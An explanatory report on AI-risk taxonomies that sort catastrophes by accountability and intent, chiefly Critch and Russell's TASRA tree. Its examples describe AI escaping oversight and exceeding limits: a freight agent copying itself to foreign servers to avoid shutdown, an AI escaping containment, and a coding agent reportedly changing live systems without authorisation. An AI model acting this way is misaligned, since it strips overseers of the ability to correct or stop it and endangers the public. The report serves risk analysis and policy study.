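# Classifying AI Catastrophes by Accountability and Intent

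## What it means to sort AI risks by accountability and intent

Taxonomies of AI risk sort the ways artificial intelligence could do serious harm. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 such taxonomies. Some classify risks by the kind of damage, such as a cyberattack or a flood of false news. Others classify them by what the AI system was trying to do, or by who made it and what they expected of it. The choice of taxonomy matters because the same disaster can fall under quite different headings.

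Suppose a company sells an AI agent that books freight for shipping firms. Some months after the release, the agent copies itself onto rented servers abroad, where the company cannot switch it off, and keeps rerouting cargo to meet a target nobody gave it. Ports jam in several countries, hospitals run out of medicine, and thousands of people die.

Classified by the agent's goal, this is misalignment, because the system escaped control to pursue a goal that its makers and customers did not share. A scheme based on the makers' expectations would instead classify it by what the company knew. The managers may have taken the agent for a minor office tool and never imagined that it could matter to whole countries. They may have expected it to transform world trade and sincerely thought it safe. Or their own testers may have watched it copy itself, and the managers shipped it anyway because a competitor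 was about to launch. The scheme puts each of these cases into a different type, even though the agent behaves identically in all three. If the agent had jammed the ports through an ordinary bug and the managers' expectations had been the same, the type would not change.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, set out such a scheme. The name is short for "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI", and both men were at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. A series of yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators leads to one of six types:

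- **Type 1, diffusion of responsibility:** no single group is primarily accountable for the technology.
- **Type 2, bigger than expected:** the creators did not expect the technology to have a major effect on society.
- **Type 3, worse than expected:** the creators expected a major effect but no substantial risk.
- **Type 4, willful indifference:** the creators anticipated harm and allowed it as a side effect of some other goal.
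- **Type 5, criminal weaponization:** the creators meant to do harm and were not acting for a state.
- **Type 6, state weaponization:** the creators meant to do harm and were acting for a state.

The managers who thought they were selling an office tool belong under Type 2, the honest optimists under Type 3, and the ones who ignored their testers under Type 4. These assignments depend mostly on accountability and intent, two terms that people use loosely in everyday speech.

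### Accountability and the senses of "responsible"

Being accountable means having to answer to somebody. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a relation between an agent and a forum, in which the agent must justify its conduct and the forum can question and judge the agent. The agent might be a person or a company, and the forum a court, an electorate or a regulator. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, also requires that the forum be able to sanction the agent. Novelli and colleagues treat enforcement as one goal among several, which a system of accountability can lack, as it often does between states because no government above them can punish anyone. This disagreement makes little difference for sorting disasters, since the point is to find out who has to answer, whether or not they are punished.

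*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) separates answerability, a duty to explain and justify, from blameworthiness. The freight company might justify its conduct by showing that it did nothing wrong, or it might offer an excuse, admitting fault but giving a reason it should not be blamed. The company can be blamed only if it can do neither.

"Responsible" is the more treacherous word, because people use it for several different relations between an actor and an event. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and distinguish four senses. Applied to the freight disaster, they come out like this:

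| Sense | What it takes | In the freight case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | The actor was a cause of the event, though not necessarily the main one | The company, but also the firm that rented out the servers |
| Role | The actor's position carries tasks, moral duties or legal duties | The testers, whose job was to look for dangerous behavior |
| Legal liability | The law can punish the actor or make it pay | In negligence law, the company, if it owed the victims a duty of care and its breach of that duty caused the harm |
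| Moral | The actor chose freely and could have foreseen the result; to deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a duty or a standard of care | Managers who overrode their testers, very probably; managers who had no way of knowing, no |

The causal sense is by far the broadest. Porter and colleagues suggest counting something as a cause if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were sufficient for the event. The server firm meets that test, and whoever invented the underlying algorithm might too. Legal liability and moral responsibility both require having caused the harm, but causing it is not enough to establish either.

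Novelli and colleagues point out that an actor can be accountable without being morally responsible. Their example is strict liability, under which a firm may have to answer for a defect that nobody there could have found. A person can also be morally responsible for something without being accountable to anyone in particular.

Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can be a cause and have tasks. They argue that it cannot have duties, legal liability or moral responsibility, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons and such systems cannot choose to act differently. Kun is more hopeful that people could make AI itself accountable, but concedes that in too many cases nobody can question today's systems, let alone sanction them. Critch and Russell's scheme does not depend on who is right about this. In TASRA, the accountable party is a unified group, such as a company, a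 military or a social movement, that one can identify as primarily answerable for creating the technology. This is looser than what Porter and colleagues call "moral accountability", which means deserving resentment, blame or punishment. The freight company is the accountable party in all three versions of the story, including the one in which nobody there deserves blame.

### Intent and foresight

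An actor intends a harm when the harm is its goal or its means to a goal, and foresees a harm when it expects the harm to happen, whether or not it wants it. The standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will. The tactical bomber attacks a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die. Both may be equally certain of the same number of deaths, but only the terror bomber needs those deaths for the plan to work.

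TASRA uses the same distinction to separate willful indifference from weaponization. A company that sells a product for profit, expecting it to make many users ill, is like the tactical bomber in that it foresees the harm but does not intend it. This does not excuse the company. The encyclopedia's entry stresses that classing civilian deaths as a side effect does not show that the pilot was not responsible for them, or that the raid was permissible. Criminal law often does not depend on the distinction. Porter and colleagues list recklessness and knowledge alongside intention as states of mind that can make an act a crime.

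Other classification schemes define intent differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the public guide to its repository of more than 1,700 risks, defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". Under that definition, the harm from the product that sickens its users is intentional, because the company expected the illness. Under TASRA, the harm is unintended and belongs in Type 4. Anyone who compares figures from the two schemes needs to account for this difference.

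Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe indicate that people more readily call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one, and many observers regard the one death as a side effect. If someone instead diverts it toward one person to spare a rare wildflower, the same observers may feel that the death was intended, although the two acts have the same structure. A classifier who already despises a company could likewise conclude that the company intended a harm it only foresaw.

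### Schemes that sort by agent

The rival, agent-centric approach sorts risks by which agent, human or AI, wanted or chose the harmful act. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent.

*Misuse* is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean to hurt someone. An *accident* is harm from an AI system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. *Misalignment* is when an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that the people it serves do not want. The term overlaps with accident, but writers tend to use it when the system seems to be pursuing a goal. *Structural risk* comes from the incentives and relations among many actors, so correcting any one of them would barely reduce the danger.

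In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued for the structural category because they thought that discussing only misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm. They cite a well-known reading of the First World War in which railway timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilization, even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them.

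The most instructive case from Porter and colleagues is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system, which would make the death a technical accident. Investigators then found that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that brake off. They feared that overcautious braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The death therefore resulted from a deliberate trade-off, not a failure of perception. Porter and colleagues note that only the safety driver, who pleaded guilty, was held criminally liable, and that prosecutors did not charge the company. One death is far below the scale that TASRA covers, but the case shows how much a classification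 can change when people examine what the makers knew.

The terms a scheme uses don't reliably show which approach it takes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts risks by "causal responsibility", which sounds close to accountability. But its categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and it attributes misalignment to the AI system itself. It would classify the freight disaster as misalignment regardless of what the managers had known.

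### The case for sorting by accountability

Critch and Russell wanted a taxonomy that covers every possible case, but they acknowledge that this is easy to achieve. Sorting disasters by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month would also cover every case, and it would be useless. In their view, a taxonomy is useful only insofar as it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. They chose to sort risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. They thought the answers were closely relevant to where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work.

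Critch and Russell objected to the habit of treating a single misaligned system as the source of every large-scale harm. Harm can also come from interactions among many systems built by different makers, or from people misusing a system that does exactly what they want. Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy covered deliberate harm and mistakes, but Critch and Russell read it as assuming that a system's creators share one intention. Several systems built for different purposes may have no shared intention behind them, which is why Critch and Russell need Type 1.

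The claim about interventions has some outside support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) matches risk-management measures to intent. It pairs deliberate harm with customer identity checks and stronger security, and unintended harm with better accountability mechanisms and analysis of past failures. But Shah and colleagues defend their agent-centric grouping on the same grounds, that risks in one group call for similar countermeasures. They may both be right. An AI laboratory can retrain a model or restrict a user, so it needs to know whether the model or the user is the adversary. A legislature can't do either directly, but it can change what companies must test for and disclose, and for that purpose the company's knowledge matters more. Critch and Russell rely mostly on invented stories to argue that sorting by accountability reveals risks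 other schemes miss. The stories make the idea plausible, but they don't show that analysts who use the tree find more risks.

### Who would use such a scheme

The most obvious users are people who write and study scenarios of future disasters. In *TASRA*, a short post announcing the paper, Critch (2023) presented the work partly as a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong, including calls from the researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio. An analyst can try to write a believable story for each type of risk. If they can't write one for a particular type, either that area is safe or they have failed to imagine what could go wrong there.

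Real incidents are harder to classify, because the classification must rely on whatever the reports contain. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes one that records the entity responsible for a risk and the intent behind it. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), language models now apply that taxonomy and several others to the database's reports to give policymakers and researchers data on trends.

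The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, treats a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business as a malfunction of Kiro, an AI coding agent that had changed live systems without authorization. TechTarget reported an anonymous source's account that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". It also reported Amazon's reply that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, which puts responsibility on whoever set the permissions. Neither the monitor's account nor Amazon's establishes what the company had expected Kiro to do with that much access, which is what someone classifying the outage by accountability and intent would most want to know.

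Lawmakers face the same choices when they define catastrophic risk. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to harms such as death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user. This criterion is agent-centric, while the rest of the definition depends on foreseeability and causal contribution. The same explainer describes a narrower test in New York's proposed RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. SB 53 asks whether a risk was foreseeable, whereas TASRA classifies risks by what the creators actually expected. If the freight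 agent ran on a model that SB 53 covers, its escape could count as a catastrophic risk even in the version where the managers honestly thought it safe, provided that they could have foreseen the danger.

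## The decision tree, question by question

TASRA's tree applies only when AI technology has led to harm at the scale of a society. Critch and Russell include damage to a large system, such as finance or the global supply chain, but they include harm to individuals only if it is widespread enough. They don't say how widespread it must be, so there is no set threshold for deaths or financial losses.

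An analyst who has such a case, real or imagined, works through up to five questions and stops at the first "no".

| | Question | If no | If yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does one unified group, such as a company or an army, answer primarily for creating the technology? | Type 1, diffusion of responsibility | Question 2 |
| 2 | Did the creators expect a major effect on society? | Type 2, bigger than expected | Question 3 |
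| 3 | Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3, worse than expected | Question 4 |
| 4 | Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | Type 4, willful indifference | Question 5 |
| 5 | Were they acting mainly for a government body? | Type 5, criminal weaponization | Type 6, state weaponization |

Question 2 concerns only the size of the effect, and question 3 covers whether it would be good or bad. For question 4, a single intended victim is enough for a "yes", but many cases with malicious creators are classified before reaching it. Suppose a programmer writes a tool to humiliate one former colleague, and strangers then adapt it to torment millions of people. The programmer meant to do harm but never expected to affect society, so the case stops at question 2 and counts as Type 2. Question 5 comes up only when the creators intended harm, so if a government's well-meant benefits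 software ruins thousands of families, the case can't be Type 6 and is probably Type 3.

Five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways, which the tree reduces to six types. Type 1 covers the 16 combinations that begin with a "no" to question 1. Type 2 covers eight, Type 3 four, Type 4 two, and Types 5 and 6 one each. A Type 1 label therefore gives the least information about what anybody knew or wanted. Some of the 32 combinations make little sense, such as creators who expect a grave risk to society but no major effect on it.

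### Why every case gets a type

Either a primarily accountable group exists or it doesn't. If it doesn't, the case is Type 1. If it does, then either that group expected a major effect or it didn't, and so on down the chain. Write A, E, R, H and S for a "yes" to the five questions in order. The types are then:

- Type 1: not A
- Type 2: A, not E
- Type 3: A, E, not R
- Type 4: A, E, R, not H
- Type 5: A, E, R, H, not S
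- Type 6: A, E, R, H, S

Every case falls under exactly one type. It falls under at least one because the two answers at each step are opposites, and under no more than one because any two lines in the list have opposite answers for at least one letter.

TASRA's decision tree gives each case exactly one type, which most taxonomies of AI risk don't do. Slattery and colleagues observed that many of the taxonomies they reviewed have overlapping categories because they aim for full coverage, and that more compact ones leave gaps. Their own causal scheme records the entity behind a risk, the intent and the timing, and it covers every case by adding an "other" level to each. They put 21% of the risks they coded under "other" because the source was ambiguous about the cause or attributed the risk to an interaction between people and AI. TASRA has no such level, so an analyst who can't tell what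 the managers expected must still pick an answer, and the resulting type doesn't record that uncertainty.

The argument also requires every question to have an answer. If many firms with different opinions built the technology, "Did the creators expect a major effect?" may not have one. Asking about accountability first removes such cases before that question comes up. Critch and Russell describe Type 1 as a hedge in case Types 2 to 6 don't cover everything.

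They borrowed the idea from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to look for all the ways a system could fail. As they describe it, the root of a fault tree is the condition to avoid, and each branch tests something, such as whether a subsystem works or how hot the room is. If the branches at every node cover all the possibilities, so do the endpoints.

That is a loose description of what engineers do. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) defines a fault tree as a diagram of the combinations of faults that would produce a chosen failure. The analyst starts from the failure and works backward in small steps, joining causes with an AND gate if all of them are required and an OR gate if any one is enough. Critch and Russell wanted fault trees to be exhaustive, but NASA cautions that the faults in such a tree "are not exhaustive", since analysts include only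 those they consider realistic.

For a real fault tree about AI, see Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by an AI that has improved itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. It requires six conditions:

- such an AI is possible;
- somebody builds the first version;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to make its goals safe fail;
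- the AI doesn't make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it.

Barrett and Baum's catastrophe happens only if all six conditions hold. The answers to TASRA's questions determine which type a catastrophe is. In the freight case, a different answer to question 3 would change the type, but the ports would still jam. The probability of Barrett and Baum's catastrophe is the product of the probabilities of the six conditions, each given the ones before it, though they did not try to estimate these. The probabilities of TASRA's six types would instead add up to the probability of societal-scale harm.

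TASRA is closer in shape to an event tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes an event tree as a diagram that starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches each time a safety system or an operator succeeds or fails. But an event tree follows an accident forward in time, whereas TASRA's questions concern who made the technology and what they had in mind. The best comparison may be the key in a botanical field guide, which identifies a plant through a series of either-or questions.

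TASRA has a type for any disaster an analyst thinks of, but analysts may still fail to think of some disasters. Jackson and colleagues report that even in cybersecurity, which has well-established taxonomies, risk models cover only part of the range of possible scenarios, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

Any advantage TASRA has must come from its choice of questions, because the paper's own example of a useless taxonomy, sorting disasters by prime-numbered dates, is just as exhaustive. Critch, however, hoped the paper would persuade a wider audience that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

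### Yampolskiy's matrix

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) uses a grid instead of a tree to classify how an AI system became dangerous. The grid crosses four causes with two periods, before and after deployment. The examples here are adapted from Yampolskiy's.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On purpose | A military builds a robot soldier | A hacker reverses the goal of a system for curing cancer |
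| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misinterprets an ambiguous command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI from an extraterrestrial signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that kept the system friendly |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops goals of its own | A system that has passed every test for years turns on people |

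Most of the problems could go in several of Yampolskiy's cells, and dangerous properties can enter a system at both stages. He did not claim that the cells were mutually exclusive.

Critch and Russell object that Yampolskiy's matrix presumes a unified intention among a system's creators. The objection is fair for "on purpose" and "by mistake", since somebody must have had the purpose or made the mistake. But Yampolskiy did notice that a group of AIs can be dangerous even when each member is safe, and listed this under "independently". It fits badly there because Yampolskiy defines that cause as a system modifying itself, and trading programs from a dozen firms can crash a market without modifying themselves.

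The matrix also lacks a heading for companies that knowingly sell a dangerous product for the money, a gap that matters at least as much for sorting by accountability. Such a company isn't aiming at harm, but it hasn't made a mistake in the ordinary sense either. The nearest heading is "by mistake", which Yampolskiy explains as the side effects of poor design, and it would group the company with firms that didn't know their products were dangerous.

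Slattery and colleagues use three axes: human or AI, intentional or unintentional, and before or after deployment. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) mistakenly attributes these axes to Yampolskiy's matrix, so readers who know the matrix only second-hand may have a different scheme in mind. Yampolskiy's original has no separate axis for human or AI, and its "environment" column has no counterpart in the three-axis version.

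### The ARCHES tree

Critch had already published a tree much like TASRA's with a different coauthor. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, were concerned only with human extinction, so their starting condition is much narrower. It depends on a term they introduced. An AI technology is *prepotent* if its deployment would meet two conditions:

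- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
- No group of people could then stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try.

A prepotent AI does not have to be as intelligent as a human. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can destroy a large organism just by copying itself faster than the immune system can cope with. They call a prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment, a far more extreme condition than misalignment in the usual sense.

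The tree starts from the deployment of a misaligned prepotent AI, or from the moment when an AI already in use becomes one. Four questions about the developers then lead to five types, 1a to 1e. (ARCHES also has Types 2a to 2d, for social conditions such as development races that make extinction more likely. They have nothing to do with TASRA's Type 2.)

This report makes the comparison between the two trees in this table. Critch and Russell do not cite ARCHES.

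| ARCHES type | Nearest TASRA type | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a, uncoordinated development: no single team was primarily responsible | Type 1 | Critch and Krueger elsewhere write "solely responsible", which would put more cases here |
| 1b, unrecognized prepotence: the team didn't see that the AI would be unstoppable | Type 2 | A major effect on society is a much lower bar than prepotence |
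| 1c, unrecognized misalignment: the team didn't see that humanity could not survive it | Type 3 | Type 3 covers any substantial risk to society |
| 1d, involuntary deployment: the team didn't permit it | None | The cases scatter across several types |
| 1e, voluntary deployment: the team permitted it | Types 4, 5 and 6 | TASRA separates these by intent, then by whether the creators acted for a state |

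Type 2 in TASRA differs from 1b in ARCHES more than it appears to. A team might expect its product to remake world trade but have no idea that it will become unstoppable. ARCHES puts this case under 1b because the prepotence is unrecognized. TASRA classifies it as Type 3 or later because the team expected a major effect, which means the case passes question 2.

Involuntary deployment (Type 1d) has no single successor in TASRA because none of TASRA's questions is about permission. One case Critch and Krueger had in mind is a well-meaning team that suspects its system is deadly and keeps it contained for study. Someone then releases it by accident, hackers copy it, soldiers seize it, or the AI acquires the goal of being deployed and escapes. Type 1d also includes systems that become deadly after release, either through interactions the team failed to control or because a war has left humanity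 less able to cope with them.

Under TASRA, the classification depends on whether the team expected its containment to hold. If the researchers were sure that nothing would get out, they expected no major effect and the case is Type 2, for which Critch and Russell give a lab leak as an example. If they thought an escape quite possible, they foresaw a substantial risk without intending harm, so the questions lead to Type 4, although "willful indifference" is a poor description of people who spent years on containment. If thieves release the system in order to kill, an analyst might treat the thieves as its creators and choose Type 5 or 6. The ARCHES label identifies a deployment that the developers did not permit, which none of the TASRA labels does.

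Voluntary deployment is easier to classify. Critch and Krueger list indifference, malice and confusion as motives for it. Indifference corresponds to Type 4, and malice to Type 5 or 6, depending on whether the developers are, for example, terrorists or a national army. In cases of confusion, a bad moral argument, possibly produced by an AI, persuades developers who would not normally threaten anyone to deploy the system. TASRA would put these developers under Type 4 if the argument led them to accept the deaths as a side effect, and under Type 5 or 6 if it led them to want the deaths.

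### What to settle before question 1

NASA tells engineers to define the failure, the scope and the level of detail before they build a fault tree. The same space mission can yield different trees depending on whether the failure is losing the vehicle, the crew or the mission. The scope includes the version of the design and the period under study, because a fault tree describes a system at one point in time. Someone using TASRA must make similar choices, and Critch and Russell give little guidance on them.

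Question 3 is about a substantial risk to society in general. Suppose the freight company had expected its agent to put millions of clerks out of work, but nobody there had imagined jammed ports. The literal answer to question 3 would be "yes", making the port disaster Type 4 even though nobody at the company foresaw it. An analyst can avoid this by naming the harm first and then asking whether the creators expected a risk of that harm. This departs slightly from Critch and Russell's wording, but it seems closer to what they meant.

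TASRA puts its questions in the present tense and doesn't give a date at which to judge what the creators knew. A company might release a product without knowing it is dangerous, learn of the danger a year later and keep selling it. This is Type 2 or 3 if judged at release, but Type 4 if judged a year later. ARCHES is more definite, asking whether the team recognized the problem before the technology was both deployed and prepotent (or, for the next question, both deployed and misaligned). So if a team releases a harmless system and later realizes, a month before the system becomes prepotent, that this will happen, it has recognized the prepotence in time. A similar rule for TASRA would count whatever the creators learned before the harm became unavoidable. Using the release date is also defensible, but an analyst who switches between the two rules will produce types that can't be compared.

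**The technology** could be one model, a product line or a whole industry. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether or not the people who made them were cooperating, so all the trading programs on a stock exchange could count as one system. TASRA uses "AI technology" just as broadly. The more broadly we define the technology, the more likely the answer to question 1 is "no", because an industry, unlike most single models, has no identifiable maker.

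The choice is harder when it is unclear which AI system caused the disaster. Critch and Krueger describe one system that builds a second, which then makes the Earth unlivable, and they leave open whether the first system caused this. Anyone classifying the disaster would have to decide, because the two systems may have different creators with different expectations.

### One blackout, three types

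Suppose twelve companies sell AI agents that trade power on a country's electricity market. Eleven of them just want to save their customers money. The owners of the twelfth, a small private firm, hold a grudge against one region, so they design their agent to create shortages there and expect it to black out a million homes. When the shortages begin, the other agents start hoarding power, and the whole country goes dark for a week in January. Thousands of people die. The twelfth agent could not have caused the national blackout alone, and without it the other eleven would have kept trading normally.

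If the technology is the full set of trading agents, no group is primarily accountable for it, and the blackout is Type 1. If it is the twelfth firm's agent, the blackout is Type 5, because the owners are a unified group who expected a major effect, foresaw the danger, meant to do harm and weren't working for a state. If it is the market leader's agent, whose makers hoped to cut the whole nation's bills and saw no danger, the blackout is Type 3. Each answer is correct for its unit, though the facts are the same. Type 1 points to rules for the whole market, Type 5 to a criminal prosecution, and Type 3 to better testing at the largest firm. The market leader would presumably prefer any answer except Type 3, which is a good reason to choose the unit before working out the type.

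The order of the questions also affects the classification. If the unit is still all twelve agents but the first question is whether the creators intended to harm anyone, "the creators" has to mean "any of the creators", because they aren't a unified group. The twelfth firm did intend harm, so the answer is "yes". None of the creators was acting for a state, so the blackout is Type 5, and the question about accountability is never asked. In Critch and Russell's order, the same blackout with the same unit is Type 1.

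Critch has since coauthored a tree that does begin with intent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. The first question in its tree is whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill. If not, the omnicide is unintentional. If so, it belongs to one of four categories, depending on whether a state, an institution, individuals or the AI itself had that intent. The intent need not have been to kill everybody. Critch and Tsimerman appeal to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a plan to murder one person can make all the resulting deaths murder. If the twelfth firm's owners had meant to kill people in the region, and the blackout had somehow killed nearly everyone, this would be an intentional omnicide, even if the other eleven companies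 had not wanted it.

A scenario can fit more than one of these categories, so Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the first one that matches. AI comes last in the order, so an AI's own intent determines the category only when no human intended to kill. The remaining cases, whether they involve diffuse responsibility, misjudged scale, honest optimism or willful indifference, all count as unintentional. Grouping them matters little for Critch and Tsimerman's main purpose, which was to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, but it would be a serious problem for a regulator who needed to tell a careless company from an unlucky one.

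## Deciding whether any one party is accountable

Type 1 in the tree covers cases where many organizations built the technology separately and had no shared intention that an analyst could examine in the later questions. Whether a case belongs in Type 1 depends on how the analyst reads question 1, which Critch and Russell word in more than one way.

The question in the tree is whether a unified group is primarily accountable for *creating* the technology. The description of Type 1 beside it covers cases where nobody is uniquely accountable for the technology's "creation or use", and the wording in the main text is "creation or deployment". The difference matters when one team builds a technology and thousands of strangers do damage with it. The team is the accountable party if only creation counts, so the case goes on to question 2, but the case is probably Type 1 if use counts too.

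### Two invented disasters

In the story that Critch and Russell call Self-Fulfilling Pessimism, scientists write an algorithm that answers questions about a person from data that anyone can find or buy, and release it for free. Employers start using it to predict which applicants are likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban it but struggle, because the data is public. Innocent people who resemble past convicts can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police also use the algorithm to prioritize investigations, so they arrest more of the unemployed. People discuss the arrests on social media, the algorithm learns from the posts, and the same people find it even harder to get a job.

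The scientists are a unified group, so on the strict reading the case moves to question 2. There it would probably be classified as Type 2, since nothing in the story suggests that they expected to reshape the labor market. Critch and Russell partly concede this when they introduce Type 2, remarking that both of their Type 1 stories already show how far a technology's effects can spread once people copy it or modify it beyond what its first creators likely intended. The argument for Type 1 is that the harm also required employers and police, and no one group controlled the whole loop.

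In the Production Web, the more ambitious story, researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing companies turn it into "management assistants" that recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work. Firms that keep people in charge are slower and more expensive, so almost every company either automates fully or closes. Most workers leave with generous severance and goods get cheaper, which gives people little reason to object. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing then trade more and more with one another, until together they need no outside input. By the time everyone agrees that these companies are doing harm, their facilities are well protected and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low. At best, humanity endures decades of hardship after shutting the web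 down, but it may instead fight a war against the companies or die out.

Critch and Russell summarize the story in four steps:

1. AI spread while it was still helping its users.
2. Institutions gradually handed control to AI because of competition. They needed to work faster internally, and they could close deals faster with partners that were also fully automated.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down or stop.
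4. Once the loop of production had closed, the companies needed people neither as workers nor as customers. They had no economic incentive to protect them and eventually harmed them.

Each company's choice in step 2 makes business sense, and no single company could have fixed the failure in step 3. This makes the story a much better fit for Type 1 than the first one, whichever reading of the question one prefers. (Other researchers regard it as a case of misalignment, a dispute that comes up again later.)

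Step 4 is the least convincing. To show that a whole industry can threaten the world, Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. That supports steps 2 and 3. But oil companies still need customers, and the story depends on companies that no longer need them.

### The flash crash of 2010

Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1 is the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. They write that trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped out over $1 trillion in minutes. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Shares in Accenture went from $39.98 to one cent and back, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000.

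The official account comes from the staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed much of the selling at first. According to *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021), these firms began to sell as well once they reached their own limits, and the high volume caused large sell orders to execute faster.

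By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices stabilized when trading resumed and soon began to rise. Critch and Russell write that humans were able to intervene afterward and reverse the damage, but in the futures market the turn came right after an automatic pause. (Aldrich and colleagues aren't sure that the pause was the cause.)

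The early conclusion fit Type 1. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." Kirilenko and colleagues compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders had not changed their trading pattern when prices fell, so their programs were apparently working as usual.

In April 2015 the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a British trader, with "spoofing", or placing large orders intending to cancel them. Sarao's software kept up close to $200 million of selling pressure for more than two hours before the 2010 flash crash, and the CFTC alleged that this contributed to the conditions behind it. The following year, Sarao admitted the allegations, including manipulation on the day of the crash, and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to the CFTC (2016). The Los Angeles Times' *Trader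 blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to a year of home detention.

Aldrich and colleagues studied the full millisecond-by-millisecond record of orders and concluded that Sarao was probably not a "but-for" cause, meaning one without which the crash would not have happened. His fake orders sat far from the current price, and such orders had little or no relationship to subsequent price changes. The researchers thought the unsettled market and the mutual fund's sale, placed by Waddell & Reed, were enough to explain the crash. They argued that even if the spoofing did set off the crash, neither Sarao nor anyone else could have foreseen that it would. They also cautioned that nobody can rerun the day or inspect the algorithms that were active.

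I think the crash fits Type 1 if the technology is the market's whole collection of trading programs, but that description does not apply to any individual who traded that day.

No trader or firm built that collection or ran it as a whole, and prosecutors never charged Sarao with being the main party behind the crash. If the technology is Sarao's software alone, there is an accountable party, and the case stops at question 2 as Type 2, because Sarao meant to cheat other traders but nothing suggests that Sarao expected to disrupt the whole market. Waddell & Reed's selling program would also be Type 2, though it involved no dishonesty. Finding a guilty trader therefore doesn't refute the Type 1 label, which depends on the unit being classified, as it did in the blackout.

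### Taking one actor away

The robust agent-agnostic process, which Critch (2021) describes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, can serve as a test for Type 1. Such a process tends to reach the same end whichever actors carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it matters little who walks in front. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one person away.

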